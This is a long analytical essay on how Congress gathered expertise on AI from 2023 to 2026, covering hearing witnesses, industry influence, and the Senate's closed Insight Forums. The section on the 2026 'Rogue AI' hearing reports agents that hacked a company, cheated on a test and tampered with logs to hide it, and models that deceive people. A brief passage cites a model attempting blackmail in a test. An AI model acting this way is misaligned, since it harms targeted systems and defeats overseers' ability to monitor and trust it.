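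Huitt's senators may have learned nothing, but hearings also inform the rest of the chamber, which has to vote on a committee's bill and usually knows less about the subject. *Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen 1998) shows mathematically that even a committee of extremists can give the chamber useful information if hearings take effort to hold and contain some real evidence.

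Suppose a committee wants to regulate a technology whether or not it is dangerous. The rest of the chamber wants the rule only if the chance of serious danger is at least 50 percent, and initially puts it at 30 percent. The committee has investigated and knows whether the technology is dangerous, but the other members can't take its word because it would claim a danger either way. Without a hearing, the chamber rejects the rule.

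Suppose that witnesses at a committee hearing make a convincing case 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Passing the rule is worth 100 points to the committee, and the chamber passes it only after convincing testimony. A hearing takes staff work and time that would be worth 50 points if spent on other bills. A committee that knows the danger is real can expect 80 points from a hearing, so it should hold one. A committee that knows there is no danger can expect only 20, so it does better not to.

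The chamber cannot trust every committee that holds a hearing, because a committee with nothing to show would then give up 50 points to gain 100. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behavior. A committee that knows of a real danger always holds a hearing, while one that knows there is none bluffs by holding one about 11 percent of the time. The chamber always passes the rule after convincing testimony and does so three times in eight after weak testimony. A bluffing committee therefore expects 20 points from convincing testimony and 30 from weak testimony, which together equal the 50 it gives up.

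| What the chamber sees | Its estimate of the danger when a hearing costs 50 points | Its estimate when a hearing costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
| No hearing | 0% | (the committee always holds one) |
| A hearing, before anyone testifies | 80% | 30% |
| Convincing testimony | 94% | 63% |
| Weak testimony | 50% | 10% |

When a committee gives up 50 points to hold a hearing, its decision to do so raises the chamber's estimate from 30 to 80 percent before any witness speaks. The committee also has a reason to investigate, because if it did not know the answer, the chance of convincing testimony would be 38 percent, too low to justify the hearing.

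Grandstanding weakens this result. If the publicity is worth 40 points to the committee's members, a hearing's net burden on them is only 10 points, as in the right-hand column. Even a committee that knows there is no danger then expects to gain from a hearing, so it always holds one, and the chamber learns nothing from that decision. The chamber still learns from the testimony, but less than before.

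The chair's control of the witness list is a more serious problem. If the chair could find equally convincing witnesses whether or not the danger was real, the chamber would learn nothing from the testimony. Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* models this problem with the chair's power to choose witnesses, disagreement within the committee, and the gains from posturing. In practice, the chair's control is incomplete. The minority gets some witnesses, members of both parties ask questions, and outsiders can check the claims afterwards, as Marty Rimm's critics did in 1995.

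Some evidence suggests that members follow better-informed colleagues. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research on members who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. The colleagues who usually sponsored bills with them began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Joining a committee brings staff and briefings as well as hearings, so the finding doesn't show how much hearings contribute.

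A committee can also signal to people outside Congress. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* proposes that a hearing shows a federal agency how likely the committee is to try to pass a bill overruling it, so the agency may compromise before there is a bill. Something similar may have happened in 1977, when drug companies voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines while Congress was considering a law. Studies that look only at bills and votes would miss this kind of influence.

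### What makes a witness persuasive

The evidence is strongest for expertise. The 701 state legislators who found testimony influential mentioned the speaker's characteristics more often than anything else, and most of those who did described someone knowledgeable or credible. Nearly half mentioned the content, especially data and unbiased information. Zelizer's experiment also shows that information can change a legislator's position even when the person supplying it is not famous. These findings do not show that academic credentials persuade legislators. Moreland-Russell and colleagues cite earlier research in which legislators cared more about whether a speaker knew the subject and shared their interests than about degrees.

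The evidence on personal stories is less clear. Fewer legislators named them as influential, but legislators who are proud of deciding on the facts may not admit, or notice, that a story affected them. Concrete stories seem more likely to get lawmakers to take up a problem than to help them choose between two remedies. Parents' stories, for example, helped keep the Kids Online Safety Act under consideration but could not settle the dispute over its duty of care.

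Several legislators told the interviewers that they trusted witnesses with no agenda. But in Carlson's study, members proposed amendments in the words of advocates who had an open interest in the bills. The two parties' committees cite different research, which suggests that members may regard a witness as unbiased partly because they agree with the witness. Witnesses who revise their earlier views, as Roy Curtiss did on recombinant DNA, may be an exception.

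The idea that prior ties to the chair make a witness more influential is reasonable, given the chair's power over invitations, but it is mostly an assumption. Kasniunas found that a committee's politics and its chair's experience affected whether it adopted a recommendation, but did not measure personal relationships. Even if witnesses with such ties got more of what they asked for, the chair might have invited people who already agreed. Berry's testimony, for example, supported a remedy that Cruz had already chosen.

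## Who has testified on AI and which risks they put forward

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired held six hearings under the title "Oversight of A.I." Sam Altman testified at the first. The others covered principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes (fake recordings of candidates) and the views of industry insiders. Leach studied all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, to identify what witnesses and senators took for granted about AI.

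Leach listed the witnesses with their employers and the interest each represented, then coded the testimony in passages of one to six lines and grouped the passages into themes. This method, called thematic analysis, can pick up ideas that a keyword count would miss, but it depends on the coder's judgment. Leach does not report a check by a second coder. Leach supports each theme with representative quotations but does not count how often people raised or disputed it.

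### The 21 witnesses

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry," counting ten of sixteen as industry representatives. But the paper's appendix lists 21 people, and a recount gives different numbers.

| How the appendix classifies them | Number | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (NVIDIA), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
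| Mixed or former industry ties | 5 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris |
| News and broadcasting | 3 | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

The industry's share is therefore 38 percent on a strict count and 62 percent counting everyone in the second row. But that row includes two witnesses who were not there to speak for the industry: Marcus, who criticized the AI companies, and Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified about its failings.

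Sorting the witnesses by employer, as Ban and colleagues do, allows a comparison with other hearings. Nine of the 21 (43 percent) came from companies, compared with an average of about 8 percent at House hearings. Seven, or a third, came from universities and research institutes, which average about 9 percent. Federal officials are normally the largest group, but none testified, probably because no agency was in charge of AI. No union sent a witness either. Each panel had only three or four witnesses, so each one from a company took up a large part of the hearing.

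### Three ideas that senators and witnesses shared

Throughout the hearings, Leach found the idea that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without noting that current systems could not do this. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach argues that if the expected benefit is that large, any present harm looks acceptable.

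Some witnesses and senators also suggested that nobody can stop AI. Dally said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same image. Altman contrasted giving society time to adjust to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Both options assume that someone will build it. Blumenthal said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

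Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies build American values into their products and must stay ahead of other countries. Gupta warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with a market-driven American tradition. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that China was building AI to reinforce its Communist Party's values. He wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

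Leach sees a contradiction in this testimony because witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that regulation could stall it. The two claims are compatible if AI is unstoppable worldwide and only the American lead is fragile. Companies made that argument much more forcefully in 2025.

The quotations show senators and executives using the same ideas, but they are weaker evidence that the senators got those ideas from the executives. Booker used the genie image in May 2023, before Dally used it in September. Richard Durbin listed the possible benefits of AI that Leach quotes in an opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Leach's quotation stops just before Durbin's next sentence, which begins "And then, of course, the danger, and it's profound" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. Leach also concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to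 dismiss laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI, but at the first hearing Blumenthal said some uses were so risky that government ought to restrict or even ban them.

### Warnings that the study leaves out

Leach describes language models as machines that copy patterns without understanding and treats most talk of AGI as hype. From that position, a warning that AI may become dangerously capable can look like another form of advertising. This probably explains why the study quotes Russell on the economic value of AGI and mentions Bengio mainly for signing a letter that called for a pause. It does not quote Amodei.

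Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to the subcommittee in July 2023. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that human-level systems might be only years away and wanted governments to limit access to the most powerful ones. Russell proposed that regulators be able to force a system off the market if it broke the rules. At the last of the six hearings, Saunders warned that future systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own.

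These warnings complicate Leach's account because some came from the industry and were arguments for regulation. Leach could reply that predictions of catastrophe also suit companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination and pollution. Companies may have that motive, but the predictions could still be right. Within about two years of Saunders's testimony, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into a real company during a test. Leach's stronger point is that few of the people AI already harms testified at these hearings.

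### Licensing in 2023, "disastrous" in 2025

At the May 2023 hearing, the three witnesses proposed different remedies because they saw different sources of danger. Altman thought the danger came from very capable models, and suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for specifics, Altman proposed an agency that could take away a license.

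Montgomery asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She also wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and to test high-risk systems for bias. Her approach would put more of the burden on businesses that use AI in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, than on those that build general-purpose models.

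Marcus attributed the risks to unreliable systems and the companies' haste to release them. He described the big companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, much as regulators require clinical trials for drugs. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties, including Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

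Senators sometimes changed the subject of a warning, and Blumenthal moved one from human extinction to jobs within a single question. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman answered about jobs, predicting that new and better ones would appear. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that he and others in the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

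Altman next appeared in Congress on May 8, 2025, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" before the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired. The other witnesses were Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. All four were company executives, so the panel would score 0 on Ban and colleagues' diversity index. Lima-Strong's (2025) introduction to the hearing in *Transcript* described "a notable shift in posture" since 2023. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) called the senators "largely friendly and deferential."

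| | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Suggested licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold | Agreed that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Standards and checks | Supported independent audits and published test results | Said federal standards were not needed but could help, and that industry should work them out first |
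| Self-regulation | Called government intervention "critical" | Said self-regulation was not enough, but feared that regulation could go too far |
| American leadership | Wanted it so that AI would develop with democratic values | Wanted it so that the world would use American products |

The U.S. Senate's record of the 2025 hearing shows a real contrast, but a less complete one than the word "disastrous" suggests. Cruz had asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's, a loaded description that few witnesses would have endorsed. Altman also agreed with Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. But licensing is a form of prior approval, and unlike in 2023, he did not suggest requiring it for the most capable models. Smith, who had supported licensing for high-risk AI at the subcommittee's September 2023 hearing, now warned against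 "preapproval requirements," including those of the states.

Altman said that as he learned how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation would go too far. The politics had also changed. President Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz wanted less regulation, so a request for licensing had little chance and would have annoyed people whose help the companies wanted on energy and exports. A cynical reading of his 2023 position is that licensing would have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he said then that new rules should not stop small companies or open-source projects. It is unclear from the record which motive mattered most, but his advice on the same question reversed in two years, while the danger he had described did not go away.

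The companies later moved back toward supporting regulation. *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (PBS News, September 2026) reported that some prominent industry leaders were calling for stronger government oversight. OpenAI said that month that it wanted to work with Congress on safety legislation that "materially raises the safety bar."

### The race with China

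The idea of a race with China was already part of the debate in 2023. Five weeks after Altman first testified, the House Science Committee held a hearing with witnesses from the RAND Corporation (a research institute), a venture capital firm, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), Harvard and Georgetown. According to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the chair, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, asked how Congress could support AI innovation in the national interest. He cited a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities that published the most AI papers were Chinese, and called for safeguards "without overregulation." Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, also wanted to preserve American leadership but mentioned misinformation, discrimination and possible threats to human existence.

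In this frame, the harm is that China takes the lead in AI, and the cause is partly American regulation. The remedy is to build faster and limit what China can buy. At the May 2025 hearing, Altman said the United States was ahead, but by "not a huge amount of time." Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He pointed to Huawei, the Chinese company whose telecommunications equipment had spread through developing countries before the United States responded. Su and Intrator wanted export rules that would let American companies sell widely.

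The frame also turned other risks into arguments for speed. CoreWeave's written testimony cited a federal estimate that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and might use up to 12 percent by 2028, and presented this growth as a reason to approve power plants and transmission lines faster. Senators discussed electricity supply at length and hardly mentioned pollution.

In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party also took up the danger of losing control of AI. Its hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead," included testimony from Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, and Thomas Mahnken, a defense scholar. Clark said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and that "we have to get safety right." He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data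 center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall described two races, a familiar one for economic and military advantage and another to build superintelligence, which everyone might lose. He recommended limited talks with China on the second.

Members responded to both themes. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, warned of a rogue AI army and promoted a bill to require AGI to follow human values. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about Anthropic's finding that its Claude model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. Clark answered that companies should publish such results and that testing would help. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better." Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence at the end of her time, so no witness could reply.

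In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised much of Clark's testimony but argued that he reassured members when he should have told them how worried Anthropic was. For example, Clark answered a question about workers with general remarks on adaptation, although Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Clark may have judged that alarming testimony would put off a committee that wanted to hear about winning. One member, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, had already asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, citing its staff's links to the Biden administration.

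The framing of AI as a race with China remained strong in 2026. Prokerala's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, Tim Scott, the Republican chair, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, both wanted to keep advanced American chips from China. Warren added that AI could "further rig our economy," and the two did not agree on domestic rules.

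### State laws and children's chatbots

In September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Darrell Issa of California held a hearing on whether federal law should override state AI laws. *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Republicans invited Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center. All three argued that state laws could stifle innovation. Thierer offered options ranging from a general moratorium on state AI rules to a narrower ban covering only rules on the most advanced models or on algorithmic bias. Democrats and their witnesses defended state safeguards and the common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for injuries.

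These three Republican witnesses reached a conclusion close to what Smith and Intrator had told the Senate in May, though none of the three worked for an AI company. Counting only the witnesses who work for AI companies would therefore understate how often a committee hears a position that suits those companies. The three were not necessarily speaking for the industry, since scholars can oppose a patchwork of state laws for their own reasons.

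A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard from Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Hawley accused companies of putting profit ahead of safety and wanted victims to be able to sue. Blumenthal wanted the law to treat AI as a product and require companies to test its safety before releasing it.

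Congress had heard about the danger before the parents testified. In May 2023, Marcus described a language model that seemed to have contributed to a person's suicide, and a chatbot that helped someone posing as a girl of 13 plan how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. In May 2025, Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked Altman about children, and Altman said they needed much more protection than adults. He also said that people's growing reliance on AI for emotional support needed careful attention. The parents described the same danger, but they added two deaths and a frame that senators already knew from the social media hearings.

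### The "rogue AI" hearing

On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks." In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computer systems during a cybersecurity test. The break-in was the kind of focusing event that had been missing in May 2023. Marcus had already mentioned agents then, warning that programs with direct access to the internet might have drastic effects on security.

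Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explained the Hugging Face incident, and *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his figures. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on a test and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an "offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

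Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, testified that models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He thought companies might build fully automated AI researchers within two years. When Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how long until AI systems communicated in ways people could not interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was only partly in English and that they could not fully understand.

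Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies handing the design of new AI systems to existing ones. Kurt Gaudette, of the cybersecurity firm Dragos, warned about people using AI as a weapon. He described an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

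Speakers at the hearing also proposed remedies. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage caused by reckless design, and users to pay for reckless deployment. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said people could already sue under state negligence and product liability law. But criminal hacking laws, he said, often require proof of intent, which makes little sense for a machine. He wanted developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay without proof of fault, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Hobbhahn wanted independent testers inside the companies throughout development, and he wanted companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

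These proposals assume different kinds of harm. Liability law gives companies a reason to be careful and requires them to compensate victims afterwards, so it suits harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. Testing during development better suits the danger Hobbhahn described, in which a system deceives the people in charge of it and the damage may be too large for anyone to pay for.

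Concern about competition with China limited how far Hawley could move his own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed close to President Trump's position. Joni Ernst of Iowa argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught between the dangers of AI and of falling behind China. Gallego asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His question was useful because those who warned of a race with China had mostly assumed that it would accept any risk to win, and witnesses had offered little evidence for that.

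Altman did not appear, and Hawley said he had declined an invitation. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The public therefore heard about the incident from an outside evaluator, while lawmakers could hear the company's account in private. Two weeks earlier, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and two others had been due to brief senators privately on AI's dangers, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

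Not every committee changed how it treated AI after the focusing event. On December 1, 2026, two months after senators had discussed rogue agents, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing that was again about AI's benefits. Its full title ended "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery." The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists four witnesses: the mathematician Terence Tao, two founders of life science companies and the head of an organization called A11yVets.

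### Which risks had few witnesses

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI hearings and witness types for each Congress. The historical data sets either stop by 2018 or leave out witnesses. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight hearings and three Senate briefings on AI after Altman's 2023 testimony, but that covers only part of one Congress.

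The online tracker *Hearings* is a partial list, by its own description, of committee meetings from March 2025 to May 2026. It omits the June 2025 hearing with Clark and Issa's hearing on state laws. It also lists every meeting of any committee with AI in its name, so its 40 entries include sessions on court packing and the stone slab industry. About 25 entries are hearings on AI itself. Six of those belong to a House Education and Workforce series called "Building an AI-Ready America," and five have titles about China or a race. Two concern chatbots, one concerns biological security and one concerns the use of copyrighted work. None of the titles mentions people losing control of AI. The titles show what chairs chose to advertise, but they are only a rough guide to what a hearing covered, as the June 2025 hearing shows.

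Jobs came up often, but workers seldom raised the subject themselves. In 2023 Blumenthal called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare, and Altman, Montgomery and Marcus answered him. A member of the Alphabet Workers Union sent a letter, which the committee printed near the end of the hearing volume. The 2026 Education and Workforce hearings focused mainly on how to train people for AI. *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, reports that the four witnesses at the first hearing came from universities, nonprofits and business, and that speakers also wanted safeguards and fair access. Hearings framed around training workers leave little room for a witness who wants to slow automation or share its profits.

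Witnesses also said little about the environmental costs of AI or about the workers who label data and review disturbing content for AI companies. Discrimination received more attention in 2023, when Montgomery asked for bias tests, than in 2025, when Thierer treated state rules on algorithmic bias as ones Congress might override. Occasionally a witness spoke for civil liberties. In June 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from Google, Corridor (a security company), the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Only the Electronic Frontier Foundation's witness came from outside the industry and its associations.

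Loss of control, by contrast, became the announced subject of a hearing by September 2026, after Bengio and Russell raised it in 2023 and Clark and Beall raised it in 2025 at a hearing on China. People concerned about this risk had researchers and nonprofits that could supply witnesses, and later an incident to cite. People who worry about pollution near data centers also have organizations, but committees had mostly invited those organizations' opponents to explain why the country needed more power.

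### Can Congress rely on company witnesses?

The best argument for inviting company witnesses is that they know things nobody else does. A developer sees its models months before the public, runs most of the tests and knows which safeguards failed. Congress has had no technology assessment office since 1995, and professors cannot study systems they have no access to. Executives have sometimes volunteered bad news, as Amodei did on biological weapons and Clark did on blackmail. Public testimony also creates a record, which allowed senators and reporters to show how far Altman's position had moved between 2023 and 2025.

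The main objection to relying on company witnesses is that they decide how much to reveal. A senator who does not know that a test took place cannot ask about its results. Companies also have an interest in which rules Congress adopts. IBM sells AI to other businesses, so rules on particular uses would leave it freer as a developer than licensing would. Montgomery's argument for such rules may still be right, and many independent scholars also prefer them. But a senator cannot tell from a panel of only companies which parts of their advice are technical and which are commercial. An executive's forecast of whether AI will help or hurt workers, for example, is not obviously better than a labor economist's.

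Former employees such as Saunders and Kokotajlo solve part of this problem, because they knew how OpenAI worked and no longer depended on it. But the field changes within months, so their knowledge soon goes out of date, and people who resigned over safety are not neutral observers. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have more current knowledge, and Painter's testimony was more specific than anything senators had heard from a chief executive. But his figures must have come, directly or indirectly, from OpenAI's own records, and evaluators who need a company's permission to test its next model have a reason to soften their criticism.

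In 2023, Marcus proposed giving independent scientists access to systems before release. If that access were a legal right, it would directly address the dependence, because a witness could tell a committee what a company had left out without risking the next invitation. Committees would still need company witnesses, since only the company can say what it plans to build or commit itself to a safeguard. Painter's figures would have helped senators question Altman about the Hugging Face incident, but the company had sent nobody to answer.

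## Public hearings, closed forums and the contest over which committee handles AI

OpenAI sent nobody to the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, but its staff held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the weeks before it. Companies have long lobbied in private alongside hearings. In 2023 the Senate's leaders went further by moving their main discussion of AI into closed forums, where lawmakers met with invited experts without public access or a full official record.

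### What changes when experts speak in private

Experts and senators can both be franker in private. If an executive publicly admits that a product failed, plaintiffs may use the admission in a lawsuit. In private, a senator can ask a basic question without embarrassment and has less reason to grandstand when voters aren't watching.

The main drawback of closed forums is that nobody can later hold speakers to what they said. Altman's change of position on licensing between 2023 and 2025 is plain because he spoke on the record both times. Outsiders also lose the chance to correct mistakes. Marty Rimm's critics were able to correct his 1995 study once they could read it. Reporters cannot spread an argument they have not heard. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a critical frame gains force as news of it draws in new participants, so a warning in a closed room has less effect on the agenda than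 the same warning at a hearing.

### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, saying that traditional committee hearings would not be enough. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators held three introductory briefings over the summer, one of them classified, and then nine forums between September 13 and December 6. They invited every senator. Miller (2023) followed the meetings for the news site Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

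The hosts kept reporters and the public out of the first forum and promised a summary afterwards, according to VentureBeat. Each guest had three minutes. Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke about the danger AI poses to human existence, and Mark Zuckerberg discussed whether companies should release their models openly. IBM's chief executive opposed licensing, as IBM's witness had in public four months earlier. Fortune (2023) got this account from someone in the room who would not be named because of the forum's rules.

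The Daily Beast counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests. The hosts later published a list with 31 names for that day, but nine are a second person from an organization already on it. Without those nine, the total for all the forums falls from 174 names to 165, the number Fortune (2023) reported. The table sorts the 165 by employer, counting investors, law firms and consultancies as companies.

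| Forum | Guests | From companies | From unions | What the hosts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening forum | 22 | 11 | 3 | All agreed that government should support AI and set limits |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 1 | All wanted much more federal research money |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 5 | Many wanted employers to start training staff |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 8 | 1 | Some wanted tests for bias before use |
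| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 0 | Guests proposed watermarks and voter education |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 | 1 | Guests found it hard to say who is liable for harm |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 8 | 3 | Many said transparency would help oversight |
| 8. Long-term risks | 17 | 7 | 1 | Guests differed widely on catastrophic risk |
| 9. National security | 21 | 9 | 1 | All wanted the United States to stay ahead |

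Companies supplied 63 of the 165 guests at the closed forums (38 percent), and unions supplied 16 (10 percent). Another 49 came from think tanks and nonprofits, though these included groups close to industry, such as the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt chairs. At Blumenthal's six hearings on AI, the best-known public hearings of the period, 43 percent of the witnesses came from companies and none from unions. The forums therefore had a somewhat broader guest list.

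The criticism that companies dominated the forums best fits the first and fourth, where half of the guests came from companies. The first forum also got most of the attention, and Axios (2023) reported that the second drew far less press coverage. Schumer had called the first guest list balanced, but more than 70 artists who use generative AI complained that nobody would speak for them, according to Axios (2023).

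### Inside the room

Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking the 17 guests to give, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)," the probability they assigned to a catastrophe from advanced AI, and their "p(hope)." Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, gave a double-digit figure. Stuart Russell rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended on what people decide to do. He later said that several guests had answered zero and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI.

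If Russell was right, senators learned something important about whose reassurance to trust, but nobody outside the room can check. Most of the guests' written statements are online, while their spoken answers are not. A hearing transcript would show who said zero. Besides the hosts, the only senators who attended any part of that forum were Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

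The hosts could still shape the discussion, as a chair does at a hearing. Schumer mentioned China eight times in his opening remarks of about 450 words at the national security forum, and he put his first questions to Schmidt. Many industry guests urged the government to "make big bets on AI." Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical workers, objected that the bets would cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Miller reports that guests said little about whether the government should buy more military AI at all.

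Todd Young said before the seventh forum that he had expected more disagreement. At that forum, the actors' union supported a bill giving people a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness, while the film studios' association wanted stronger protection for free speech. Both sides explained their positions to Miller, so closing the forum did not keep those positions secret.

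### What the senators wrote afterwards

The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. Their most specific recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, as soon as possible. Every guest at the second forum had supported spending on that scale, but the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress that had reported before the forums began.

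The senators were much less definite about risk. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and to consider rules that depend on what a system can do. They also asked whether the law needed clearer standards for who is liable when AI causes harm. They wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. They did support a comprehensive privacy law, and asked committees to consider banning "social scoring," in which a government uses AI to rate its citizens.

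The money and the rules probably differed because the hosts aimed to identify areas of consensus. Companies, professors and unions could all support more research funding, but they disagreed on catastrophic risk, so the senators left that question to the committees. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

### Was it right to close the doors?

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose report fills most of the printed record of the May 2023 hearing. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that Schumer gave technology executives extraordinary access while neither the press nor the public could assess their claims. They point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though its subject was national security. They had written to Schumer in June 2023, before the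 forums began, asking him to open future meetings and release the briefing materials.

The hosts said in their roadmap that they chose the format because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction and because they wanted an "unvarnished" discussion in which experts could challenge one another. According to Fortune (2023), Schumer also defended the private meetings, saying senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject, and compared the meetings to the process behind the 2022 law that subsidized chip manufacturing.

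The first reason justifies meeting outside the committees, but it does not explain why the meetings had to be private. Only candor explains that, and the evidence for it is mostly participants' impressions. One guest at the second forum told VentureBeat that it was a constructive exchange in good faith. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators sat through the first forum without asking questions, but she was describing a different meeting, so both accounts may be right.

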